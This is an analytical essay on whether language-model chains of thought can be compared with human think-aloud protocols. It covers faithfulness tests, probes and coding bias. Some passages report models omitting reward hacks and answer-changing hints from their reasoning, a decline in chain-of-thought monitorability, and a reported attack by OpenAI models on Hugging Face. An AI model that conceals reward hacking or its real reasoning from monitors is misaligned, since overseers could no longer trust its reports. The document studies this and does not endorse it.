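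Suppose two players explore the same ten states and nine moves, but only one then makes the final move to 24. Their graphs differ by one state and one move, so the distance is 2/21, or about 0.10. By this measure, a player who solves the problem can be much closer to one who fails than to one who solves it another way. The measure also leaves out the order of the players' moves, unless the researcher adds it separately.

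Hamel tested the order of steps by counting transitions, or pairs of consecutive steps. In 12 transcripts from architects, his model of the design process allowed 2,818 of the 2,829 transitions. The fit is close, but van Someren and colleagues point out that a model that allows many different sequences predicts less. Counting transitions also checks each step only against the one before it, so two traces could share most of their transitions while following different overall plans.

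Measuring text similarity requires no coding scheme. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) used software that converts each remark into a list of numbers, so that remarks with related meanings tend to get similar lists. It then calculated the cosine of the angle between the human and model lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. This method works for any subject, but "six minus five is one" and "six minus five is two" will probably score as nearly identical, although only the first is right. The theory of what makes remarks similar is built into the software, where it is harder to inspect than in a list of codes.

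In *HugAgent* (2025), software turns people's answers into graphs of how they think their beliefs affect one another. These graphs show how a person's reasons fit together, but not which steps the person tried and abandoned.

### When a language model codes both sides

Van Someren and colleagues recommend coders with no stake in the results, and a language model has none. However, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that models can do worse on particular linguistic styles, and that such errors can distort a study's conclusions even when overall agreement is high. Human think-alouds and model traces differ greatly in style, so a model may code one less accurately than the other.

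Suppose that people and models both check their answers in 40 percent of traces. The coder catches 90 percent of the checks in model traces, where they look like "Let me verify this result," but only 60 percent of those in human traces, where they may be only "...yeah." If it never reports a check that isn't there, it will find checking in 36 percent of model traces and 24 percent of human ones. With equal numbers of each, its labels are right for 90 percent of all traces, but the 12-point difference exists only because it misses more of the human checks.

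According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), estimates are unbiased only if the coder's errors average zero for every combination of the variables under study. Here the variable is whether a trace came from a person or a model. Uneven errors can reverse a result. If people really checked 45 percent of the time and models 35 percent, the same coder would report 27 percent for people and about 32 percent for models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) classes such a reversal as a type S (sign) error when both the true and the reported differences are statistically significant.

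Most evidence about how models treat human and model text comes from having them grade quality, which leaves more room for taste than labeling steps does. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave every model-written story a perfect score on several measures, including originality, even though no label showed who wrote it. Human judges' scores showed no such pattern. Using a different company's model to label the steps may not help, because *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models had a large preference for model-written text in general and no detectable extra preference for their own.

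Researchers should at least hide the source of each trace, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels naming the author changed models' scores for identical material. Even without a label, a coder can often recognize a human transcript from its "ums" and unfinished sentences. Removing these makes human and model traces harder to tell apart, but it also deletes hesitations that may be part of the reasoning.

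Researchers can also test whether a model can replace a human coder. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human in turn and approves the replacement if the model wins at least half of the comparisons, with some allowance for its lower cost. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a version for projects where different people code different items, often needs only about 100 items. But a model that passes on human transcripts could still make different errors on model traces, so humans need to code a sample of both. Researchers can then calculate the error rates separately and correct for them. In the invented example, dividing 24 percent by 0.6 and 36 percent by 0.9 gives 40 percent for both.

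## Is a model's written reasoning the same kind of evidence?

Correcting for coding errors makes the labels on human and model traces comparable, but the texts may still be different kinds of evidence. A think-aloud is speech that accompanies thinking, while a chain of thought may be part of the model's thinking, a report of it, or just the sort of text the model has learned to write before an answer.

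### Talking and writing

When the accountant says "one twenty" while working out the price of the coat, the number is already in her short-term memory. If Ericsson and Simon are right, she would also have reached 96 in silence. A model depends much more on what it writes. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. It can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so on a long problem it may have to write down an intermediate result to use it later. The nearest human equivalent is probably long multiplication on paper, where people would get stuck if they couldn't see the figures they had written.

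A model's written reasoning can include sentences that don't affect its answer and leave out things the model computed. The unneeded sentences may read just like the steps the answer depends on.

Different things also shape the two texts. A think-aloud reflects the researcher's instructions, the warm-up exercises and the speaker's habits. A reasoning model learns first from human writing and then from rewards. Puduppully and colleagues point out that in published methods such as the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depends on the answer and the format, not on the content of the reasoning. Training therefore reinforces reasoning that helps the model get answers right, whether or not a reader could follow it.

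In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare a model's written reasoning with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers try to be truthful, relevant, clear and no longer than necessary. They argue that rewarding right answers tends to keep the reasoning relevant and supported by evidence, but does nothing to make it brief or clear.

Developers can also reward the reasoning text itself, which may make it less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model's reasoning failed to mention 11.2 percent of its hacks at the start of training and 36.4 percent by the end, and signs of hacking in the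 solutions became more common. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor and rewarded reasoning that carried more information about the model's own output. Monitoring improved in all three.

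Giving a model Ericsson and Simon's instructions may not be enough to make it think aloud as a person does. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models were poor at controlling how they wrote their reasoning. OpenAI finds this reassuring, since a model that can't control the text will have trouble hiding anything in it. But the limitation may not last. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and training on model-generated data can both increase this control.

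### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

One of the two main tests of faithfulness is to change something that influences the answer and see whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model has answered the coat question correctly. Researchers ask again, but add a hint that a professor thinks the final price is the same as the original. The model now answers "the same" and writes that a rise and a fall of 20 percent cancel out, without mentioning the professor. Researchers repeat this with many questions, keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges it.

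Nisbett and Wilson tested introspection in the same way, by varying an influence and checking whether people named it. The test works better on models in one respect, because a model can answer the same question with and without the hint, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's participants usually saw only one version of the material. Those participants also explained themselves afterwards, but a chain of thought comes before the answer, so leaving out the hint is more like an omission from a think-aloud.

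Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long and careful-looking trace is not a sign of faithfulness.

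*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes those results and reports the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an answer suggested by the user, in 41,832 total runs. They acknowledged between 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that changed their answers. Model family and training method predicted these rates better than size did.

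All 12 models acknowledged hints more often than the two in Anthropic's paper, but some of that difference may come from the scoring. Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint raises the same kind of problem as coding transcripts of human reasoning. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates of acknowledgment differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

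How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones, so an average over both kinds would not represent its behavior on either.

A model's written reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate in other respects. A hint that points to option C might lead the model to consider C first and find a decent argument for it, and that argument might then settle the answer. The text would describe the reasoning fairly but omit what started it. Newell and Shanks defended the stocking shoppers in much the same way. Researchers need a test that changes the written argument to find out whether it mattered.

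Evaluators also have to choose which text to test. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers shown to the user. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but an answer is also shorter and written for a different reader, so it could omit the hint for the same reason that a written rationale omits dead ends. An evaluator who compares a think-aloud with a model's final explanation is comparing a record of work in progress with a text written for an audience.

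Some evaluators never see a model's raw reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a blog post about auditing the OpenAI model of that name, points out that OpenAI's documentation distinguishes summaries of the reasoning from the raw tokens. Someone who has only a summary can't tell whether a missing step was absent from the original or dropped from the summary, whereas a psychologist who doubts a transcript can go back to the recording.

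### Does the answer depend on the text?

The other main test is to alter the reasoning or cut it short and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, truncating their reasoning, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. According to Young, they found that the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and much less in others.

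In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every sentence and made them answer at once. On average, Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its answer during the reasoning on only 32 percent of questions, and it wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. This share varied widely between tasks. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once, ignoring brief flips.

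| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which tool to use | 1% | 4% |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 36% |
| Math problems, mostly with numeric answers | 77% | 85% |

The title claims more than the test can show. An accountant who has to answer the coat question immediately might guess "lower" without having decided, and working through the sum could still change her mind. A check that usually confirms the first guess will look redundant on average, but it is valuable when the guess is wrong. Datta and colleagues did find that stopping early could cut about 500 tokens per question while reducing accuracy by less than 2 percent, so much of the text made little difference to the score.

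As a second way to detect an early answer, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from the numbers inside its network. They compared the probe with another language model that was given only the text so far. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set that requires graduate-level science.

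On the easier questions, the probe could predict the answer long before it was clear from the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the answer never changed. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

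On the harder questions, predictions from DeepSeek-R1's text and from the probe became more accurate at almost the same rate during the reasoning. The difference between the two rates was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the easier questions. For GPT-OSS, the difference fell only from 0.435 on the easier questions to 0.227 on the harder ones, so the text can lag behind the probe even on hard questions.

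Phrases that look like a change of mind are partly informative. Boppana and colleagues say they appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but their counts for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions show a weaker pattern. Reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking made up 2.0 percent of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 percent in the others. They also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. An evaluator who gives a model credit for "noticing its mistake" will therefore sometimes be rewarding the wording rather than an actual change of mind.

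A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use, so in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) changed the internal signal as well as reading it. Their probe could predict whether a model would use a tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the signal flipped the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The reasoning then often justified the new decision, much as people gave reasons for picking photographs they hadn't chosen.

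This can apparently happen without anyone interfering. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that settles on an answer because of superficial features of the question. The model's reasoning may even mention the fact that should change the answer, yet the answer stays the same.

But models don't always decide before they reason. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that can act or abstain for its decision. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end it scored 0.976. Some of that jump may have come from the probe picking up a decision already stated in the reasoning, but the low earlier scores are evidence against an early decision.

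Even when changing the text changes the answer, the text may matter for reasons other than its meaning. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on math traces after scrambling the first 30 percent of the sentences into an unreadable block. The models learned to write such blocks, and none of their traces was valid. They still solved 75 percent of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25 percent for models that wrote no reasoning. The intact sentences after the block probably accounted for much of this improvement, but a trace can clearly help a model without being a derivation that a reader could check.

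Correct answers were also more likely to come with invalid traces as problems got harder. Among models trained only on valid traces, 0.5 percent of correct answers to 15-operation problems, the longest in training, came with an invalid trace. The figure was 7.5 percent at 20 operations and the 31.6 percent mentioned earlier at 23. These were tiny models, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a model whose traces are valid on easy cases will also produce valid traces on difficult ones, which are usually the cases evaluators want an expert for.

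### When a model has to write

The case for taking chains of thought seriously is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning. If the model needs the text to reach the answer, the text must contain some of what the answer depends on. *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) makes this argument.

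Several of the same experiments support this. Puduppully and colleagues' models solved 83 percent of problems with 20 operations when they had learned from valid traces, and 18 percent when they wrote no reasoning. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, most answers to the math problems changed during the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's text and its probe rose together on graduate-level science, which is much closer to expert work than recalling what "New World Order" means.

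Reading the reasoning also helps in practice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that it can be far more effective for catching misbehavior than monitoring actions and outputs alone. After OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the policy director Peter Wildeford said that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). But a monitor can succeed with a single incriminating sentence, while someone comparing a model's diagnosis with a doctor's needs a much more complete record to know whether the listed symptoms are the ones that mattered.

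The argument also covers only problems that a model can't solve without writing, and there are fewer of these as models improve. Pachocki found that models' performance without written reasoning improved when their base models were better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses one such change. Kahn describes it as "recurrent depth," a design in which part of the reasoning does not take place in natural language. OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol.

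OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and most of OpenAI's worrying results came from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so the trend isn't limited to OpenAI's tests.

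Like the experienced doctor who writes only "sepsis," a more capable model may write less because it needs fewer written steps. The expert's trace and the model's would then both leave out easy steps, though not necessarily the same ones.

### Comparing two incomplete records

Suppose the accountant and a model use the same cues to judge an audit, and each independently mentions 60 percent of them. On average, 36 percent of the cues (0.6 × 0.6) will appear in both traces, 48 percent in only one, and 16 percent in neither. The traces will differ on nearly half the cues, although the accountant and the model reasoned from the same ones. If the evaluator scores the model by the share of the accountant's stated cues that it also mentions, it will get 60 percent.

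Suppose another model uses none of these cues to reach its conclusion. It recognizes the case from a textbook, and mentions round amounts and consecutive invoice numbers because texts about invoice fraud usually do. If it mentions 60 percent of the accountant's cues, it gets the same score. The comparison measures how many of her cues a model mentions, so it can't distinguish a model that reasoned as she did from one that learned how auditors write.

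Puduppully and colleagues show that a model can learn to produce what looks like good reasoning by imitating its training data. Small models trained on these math problems calculated only the quantities they needed, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. But the training traces had also contained only the necessary quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that calculated everything, only 40 percent of the models' own traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 percent for the original models. When they changed which quantity a problem asked for and left the rest of the text the same, the original models sometimes calculated quantities that only the old question required. A human expert who skips irrelevant steps has usually judged them irrelevant, but a model that skips them may be following the format of its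 training data.

An evaluator can estimate how much of a match is style by comparing the model's trace with the expert's trace from a different case of the same kind. If the accountant's trace from last year's fraud matches the model's reasoning about this year's almost as well as the accountant's trace from this year does, most of the match comes from how people write about fraud. The evaluator can also renumber the invoices so they are no longer consecutive. If the accountant then stops flagging the invoices and the model doesn't, they judged the case differently, even if their original traces matched word for word. If both stop, the numbering affected both judgments, even if only one trace mentioned it.

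## How do human and model reasoning traces differ?

An evaluator comparing the accountant's reasoning with a model's would find little research to build on. Four recent studies compare model traces with human reasoning, but none recorded experts solving the same problems as the models.

Li and colleagues had members of the public think aloud about everyday problems and gave the same problems to models. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* compared chemistry students with a model imitating them. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied a scheme for coding human problem solving to model traces. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared how long people take with how much models write.

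| Study | The people | What people and models did | What measured the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 236 people recruited online | Both solved the same 30 problems, but people spoke and models wrote | GPT-4.1, using 28 codes |
| *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* | 10 chemistry students | Students solved problems with tutoring software, and the model wrote what a student might say next | Software that scores similarity of meaning |
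| Li, Fan and colleagues | None | Models solved 100 math problems | GPT-5, using eight codes |
| De Varda and colleagues | Volunteers | Both solved the same problems | A clock for people, a token count for models |

### Thirty everyday problems

Li and colleagues compare people with models using 1,346 think-alouds and 450 model traces, one from each of 15 models on each of 30 problems. This is a very large sample for think-aloud research. The study's total of 192,000 model traces makes the comparison sound larger than it is, because nearly all of them come from problems that no participant saw. The total also includes 18,000 traces from a curated set of image problems, which the study counts as one of its 18 "models."

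Ten of the problems are calculations presented as short stories. Ten require a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are case analyses, which involve several parties and have no single right answer. In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer your texts but is warm and attentive in person, and you have started to feel hurt. Li and colleagues wrote the problems to require no specialist knowledge. That suits a study of how people in general reason, but it makes the results weak evidence of how a doctor or an auditor reasons.

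GPT-4.1 scored each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, giving 0 if an element was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Every element that people used also appeared in the model traces. After a correction for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the model traces. People showed more awareness of their own knowledge and limits, and of their circumstances.

Some of this is probably because the participants and models interpreted the task differently. A participant working on the texting problem said that "the reason it hurts is because timely texting is important to me." In the same example, Olmo-3-7B set out to analyze a situation that "the user described." The participant imagined being the hurt friend, while the model advised one, so the participant had more reason to talk about feelings and circumstances.

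The models' lead in the other 25 elements is hard to interpret too. The median model trace had 475 words and the median human one had 326, and longer traces contain more elements. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the logarithm of the trace's length. That raises the scores of a typical human trace by about 2 percent and lowers those of a typical model trace by about 4 percent, a small correction given that the model trace is nearly 50 percent longer. People also leave well-practiced steps unsaid, as Li and colleagues point out, so a lower human score may mean only that they said less.

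Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to code the traces. They refined its instructions using two people's scores for a pilot set of think-alouds from 18 volunteers. Because the pilot contained only human traces, it can't show whether GPT-4.1 codes human and model text equally well.

Early press reports describe an older version of the paper, with the same title but only 54 human traces, so readers may come across different findings. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported that people use more abstraction than models. In the latest version, which has 25 times as many human traces, abstraction is more common in the model traces (0.79 compared with 0.49).

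### Checking when there is nothing to recalculate

The most interesting difference is in self-monitoring, which changes with the type of problem. The table lists the change in each score between the story problems and the case analyses.

| Element | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|
| Checking individual steps | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Judging whether the reasoning is on track | −0.08 | −0.72 |
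| Setting and adjusting goals | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Awareness of one's own knowledge and limits | +0.12 | −0.16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people monitor their thinking more when they are uncertain, while models monitor theirs when an answer can be verified. They suggest that training causes this difference, because developers reward models for correct answers that a program can check. A model that has learned to check its work by redoing calculations can't use that method on a dispute between a landlord and a tenant if there is nothing to calculate.

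Models seem to check their work much more than people do when there is a sum to redo, and about as much when there isn't. Across all 30 problems, models scored 0.67 for checking steps and people scored 0.41. If scores changed evenly across the three types of problem, models went from about 1.05 on story problems to 0.29 on case analyses, and people went from about 0.49 to 0.33. The same calculation for judging overall progress gives 0.58 for models and 0.57 for people on case analyses. On those problems, models are clearly below people only in awareness of their own limits.

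### How failure shows

Readers can apparently tell more easily when a person's reasoning has gone wrong than when a model's has. Human traces scored 1.81 for logical coherence when the answer was correct and 1.02 when it was incorrect. The gap for models was less than a quarter as large, because almost every model trace was coherent whether or not the answer was right. People who got the answer wrong also talked more about themselves, saying things like "I am not good at this type of problems."

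Incorrect model traces were instead weak at checking steps, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.79 for correct ones. If this result holds up, evaluators reading model traces should worry less about contradictions and more about missing checks.

There are reasons to doubt that incoherence is a sign of failure. GPT-4.1 judged both the coherence of each trace and the correctness of its answer. For problems without a verifiable answer, Li and colleagues use a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and count a response as incorrect if GPT-4.1 rates it worse. By this standard, people were wrong in 836 of their 1,346 attempts. Someone who rambled toward a sensible conclusion could easily be rated both incoherent and incorrect, which would make the two seem related.

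The evidence about failing models is also weaker than it seems. Judging by the reported averages, about four-fifths of the 450 model traces were correct, so roughly 90 were incorrect. If many of those were case analyses, where models check less anyway, failing traces would contain fewer checks for that reason alone. The story problems are a better test because their answers can be verified with arithmetic.

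### What comes first

Li and colleagues also looked at the order of the steps. In the large collection of model traces, 45 percent of those on diagnosis problems started by reasoning forward toward a solution, which was the most common opening. Traces that led to correct answers tended to begin by picking out the relevant features of the problem. On the 30 shared problems, people most often began that way on the diagnoses and case analyses.

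How human and model reasoning traces differ depends on the problem. On story problems, successful people and successful models both began by reasoning forward, and the sequences most associated with success in the two groups share five of their seven elements. One of the five, logical coherence, doesn't happen at a particular moment, so it has a place in the order only because the coder has to mark a passage where it appears.

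To test whether order matters, Li and colleagues turned the successful sequences into instructions and placed them before new problems. For a dilemma, the instructions tell the model to isolate the conflicting values before it generates possible resolutions and follows them through. For the five most accurate of the 15 models, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems, which have unclear goals and several defensible answers, and by 18.8 points on dilemmas alone. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points across all types of problem for the five weakest models, perhaps because they struggled to follow a long plan while solving a problem.

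This shows that capable models can do better than they do by default, but it is not evidence that reasoning like a person helps, because the sequences came from successful model traces. The order may not have been what helped, since any long set of sensible instructions might have done some good. A fair comparison would give models the same advice in a different order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for problems that can't be checked. A model that followed Claude's advice about dilemmas may have produced answers more like Claude's, which GPT-4.1 would have had less reason to mark down.

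### A model playing a student

Li and colleagues let the models reason in their own way, but in the tutoring study, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce a student's next remark. They had 630 remarks from ten students, nearly all undergraduates, who had thought aloud while using tutoring software to work out quantities in chemical reactions. They gave the model the student's previous remark, sometimes along with the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

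The model imitated the students poorly. Where a student said only "Two atoms," the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and reconstructed the whole problem. Where a student said, "Let's get the second hint," the model explained the full solution. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the model's remarks averaged 0.16 for similarity to what the students said next, and 0.19 when it had the extra information.

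The extra information made the model less like a student in other ways. Its remarks followed the preceding material much more closely than the students' did, and the gap doubled from 0.22 to 0.44 when the model saw more of the problem. Some of this is repetition, since restating the problem raises the similarity score, and students with the question on the screen have no need to read it out.

The model wrote student reasoning that was too fluent, and it also overestimated students' chances of getting the next step right. It put the chance at 69 percent on average, or 83 percent with the extra information, but students got about 36 percent of the steps right. Its estimates also barely distinguished the steps that students got right from those they got wrong. A tutoring program that relied on these estimates would withdraw help too early.

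These results come from a minimal prompt that deliberately did not tell the model what novices get wrong or how they talk. A prompt with real examples might have worked better. It is also hard to say how bad a similarity score of 0.16 is without knowing how similar students are to each other, since two students at the same step might say quite different things. The difference in style is less doubtful, because a smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed it too.

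### Schoenfeld's episodes

Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, developed his coding scheme from hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. He found that success depended on both how much people knew and how they managed that knowledge. His scheme divides a solution into episodes of reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. A later version adds monitoring, in which people assess their progress.

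Li, Fan and colleagues call their version ThinkARM. It adds an eighth category for stating the answer and labels every sentence separately. GPT-5 labeled 410,991 sentences from 15 models. On 7,067 sentences that people had also labeled, its agreement with them was good for this kind of work, with a kappa of 0.83. All of those sentences came from models, so the figure doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would label a mathematician thinking aloud.

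The table gives the share of text that four of the models devoted to the main episodes.

| Model | Text available | Analyzing | Implementing | Exploring | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning and answer | 31% | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reasoning and answer | 27% | 34% | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | Answer | 23% | 41% | 3% | 5% |
| o1-mini | Answer only, reasoning hidden | 23% | 42% | 1% | 4% |

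Models that write out long reasoning explore and verify much more than models that answer directly. Their traces regularly have analysis near the start, calculation in the middle and verification toward the end. Monitoring or fresh analysis followed exploration more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, where continued calculation or the end of the solution tended to follow.

This mix of episodes is easy to copy, even though it sounds like a sensible mathematician's. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a tiny model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, divides its text in nearly the same proportions as DeepSeek-R1. But it got 36 percent of Li and colleagues' text problems right, compared with 84 percent for DeepSeek-R1. An evaluator who rewarded an expert-like mix of episodes would give the two models almost the same mark.

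The scheme also can't reveal much that is unlike human reasoning, because every sentence has to go into one of eight categories, seven of which came from watching people. Li, Fan and colleagues recorded no people, so they have no human percentages to compare with the models'. To make that comparison, researchers would have to record people working on the same 100 problems and decide how to relate a share of written text to a share of time, much of which a person may spend in silence.

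### Time and tokens

De Varda and colleagues recorded how long people took to answer each problem and how many tokens a model wrote before answering, which required no coding. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the study covered seven types of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. The ARC challenge, in which the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid, took people the most time and models the most tokens.

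*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports its main results for DeepSeek-R1. Within a task, the correlation between people's times and the model's token counts averaged .57, so token counts account for roughly a third of the variation in how long people took. Across tasks, the correlation was .97. A high correlation is easier to get across tasks, because it rests on only seven averages and almost any measure of effort will rank a grid puzzle above a sum. Hu and Wang reused six of the tasks, including logic puzzles and judgments about what caused an event. The human data for those six came from groups of 24 to 310 people, and none of the tasks requires a specialist.

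A person's solving times can match a model's token counts even when the two take different steps. Suppose the shop changes the price of the coat four times instead of twice. The accountant has more sums to do, so she takes longer. The model with the false rule, that the most recent change matters most, mentions each change before applying its rule, so it writes more. Over many such puzzles, her times and its token counts could correlate almost perfectly, although she calculates the price and the model never does. Hu and Wang describe a reply to de Varda and colleagues that makes the same point by comparing a bird with a car.

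In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of a model's reasoning affects its accuracy. They had GPT-OSS-120B solve six of the tasks with reasoning of different lengths and with none, and accuracy barely changed on five of them. On a dozen addition problems, the model also wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models write more about hard problems because they learned from examples in which hard problems had long solutions.

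Hu and Wang looked at arithmetic in more detail, comparing easier and harder sums, such as those without and with a carried digit. Models produced more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. These are really 16 comparisons, each repeated at three reasoning effort settings, and the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic. The models therefore aren't just padding every answer equally, but the result doesn't rule out that they learned from training examples that sums with a carry get longer solutions.

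Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which models trained to copy a reasoning model's output still produced text that looked like long reasoning, but the average correlation with human times fell from .64 to .34. Together with the ThinkARM result, this suggests that a small model can learn the mix of reasoning steps without learning which problems need more steps.

Perhaps the best evidence that people and models can behave differently despite similar patterns of effort comes from comparing attempts at the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that models write more when they get a problem wrong than when they get it right, while people spend less time on the attempts they get wrong. Human time and model output length can still correlate strongly across problems.

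| | Easy problem, right | Easy problem, wrong | Hard problem, right | Hard problem, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (seconds) | 5 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Model (tokens) | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

People take longer on harder problems and models write more, so average human time and average model trace length rise together. But on a given hard problem, a person who answers quickly has probably given up or guessed, while a model that writes a great deal has probably gone off track. An evaluator who treated length as a sign of care would therefore misjudge the model.

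In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave people and models unusually similar instructions, telling both to aim for the correct answer but to be as quick as they could. In each of 160 items, they read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. One story begins with Alec working at a Renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The correct explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the other is that he jumped up in front of everyone. Arthur recruited 127 people online and excluded seven for implausibly fast or very slow responses, which left 120, with about 30 answering each item.

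Arthur chose this task because the form of an item doesn't reveal its difficulty, so a model can't just write more for recognizably difficult types of problem. After controlling for item length, which strongly affects reading time, correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from .23 to .55. The correlation was .20 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model and wrote out steps only because it was prompted to. This was not reliably lower than the .33 for DeepSeek-R1.

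People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right on 82.5 percent of the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 percent of those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models are reasoning about the stories rather than remembering the answers. But with two options, 47.8 percent is about what people would get by guessing, so some of those items may be ambiguous, with an official answer no better than the other.

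### Experts nobody recorded

These studies mention experts but don't compare the models with them directly. Li and colleagues note that successful models start with the relevant features of a problem, much as the physics experts in Chi and colleagues' sorting experiment looked for underlying principles. The tutoring study likens GPT-4.1 to an expert who has forgotten what it is like to be a beginner, and suggests that the model learned this from textbook solutions.

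The second comparison may well be wrong. Where the student said "Two atoms," GPT-4.1 wrote a full derivation, but experts who are working rather than teaching tend to say less than that, like the doctor who wrote only "Sepsis from the needle." A chemist thinking aloud about the same problem might also have said "Two atoms," though for a different reason than the student. In that case, the model would have differed from the expert as much as it did from the student. Researchers could test this by recording chemists as they solve the tutoring problems and, separately, as they explain them to a student. If the model's text resembled only the explanations, the model would have learned how experts teach, which doesn't reliably show how they work.

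## Can expert reasoning serve as an answer key?

Recordings of experts at work are scarce, but in medicine evaluators already grade models against expert reasoning in other forms. Four are common.

| Expert reference | What the experts provide | Distance from a record of thinking as it happened |
|---|---|---|
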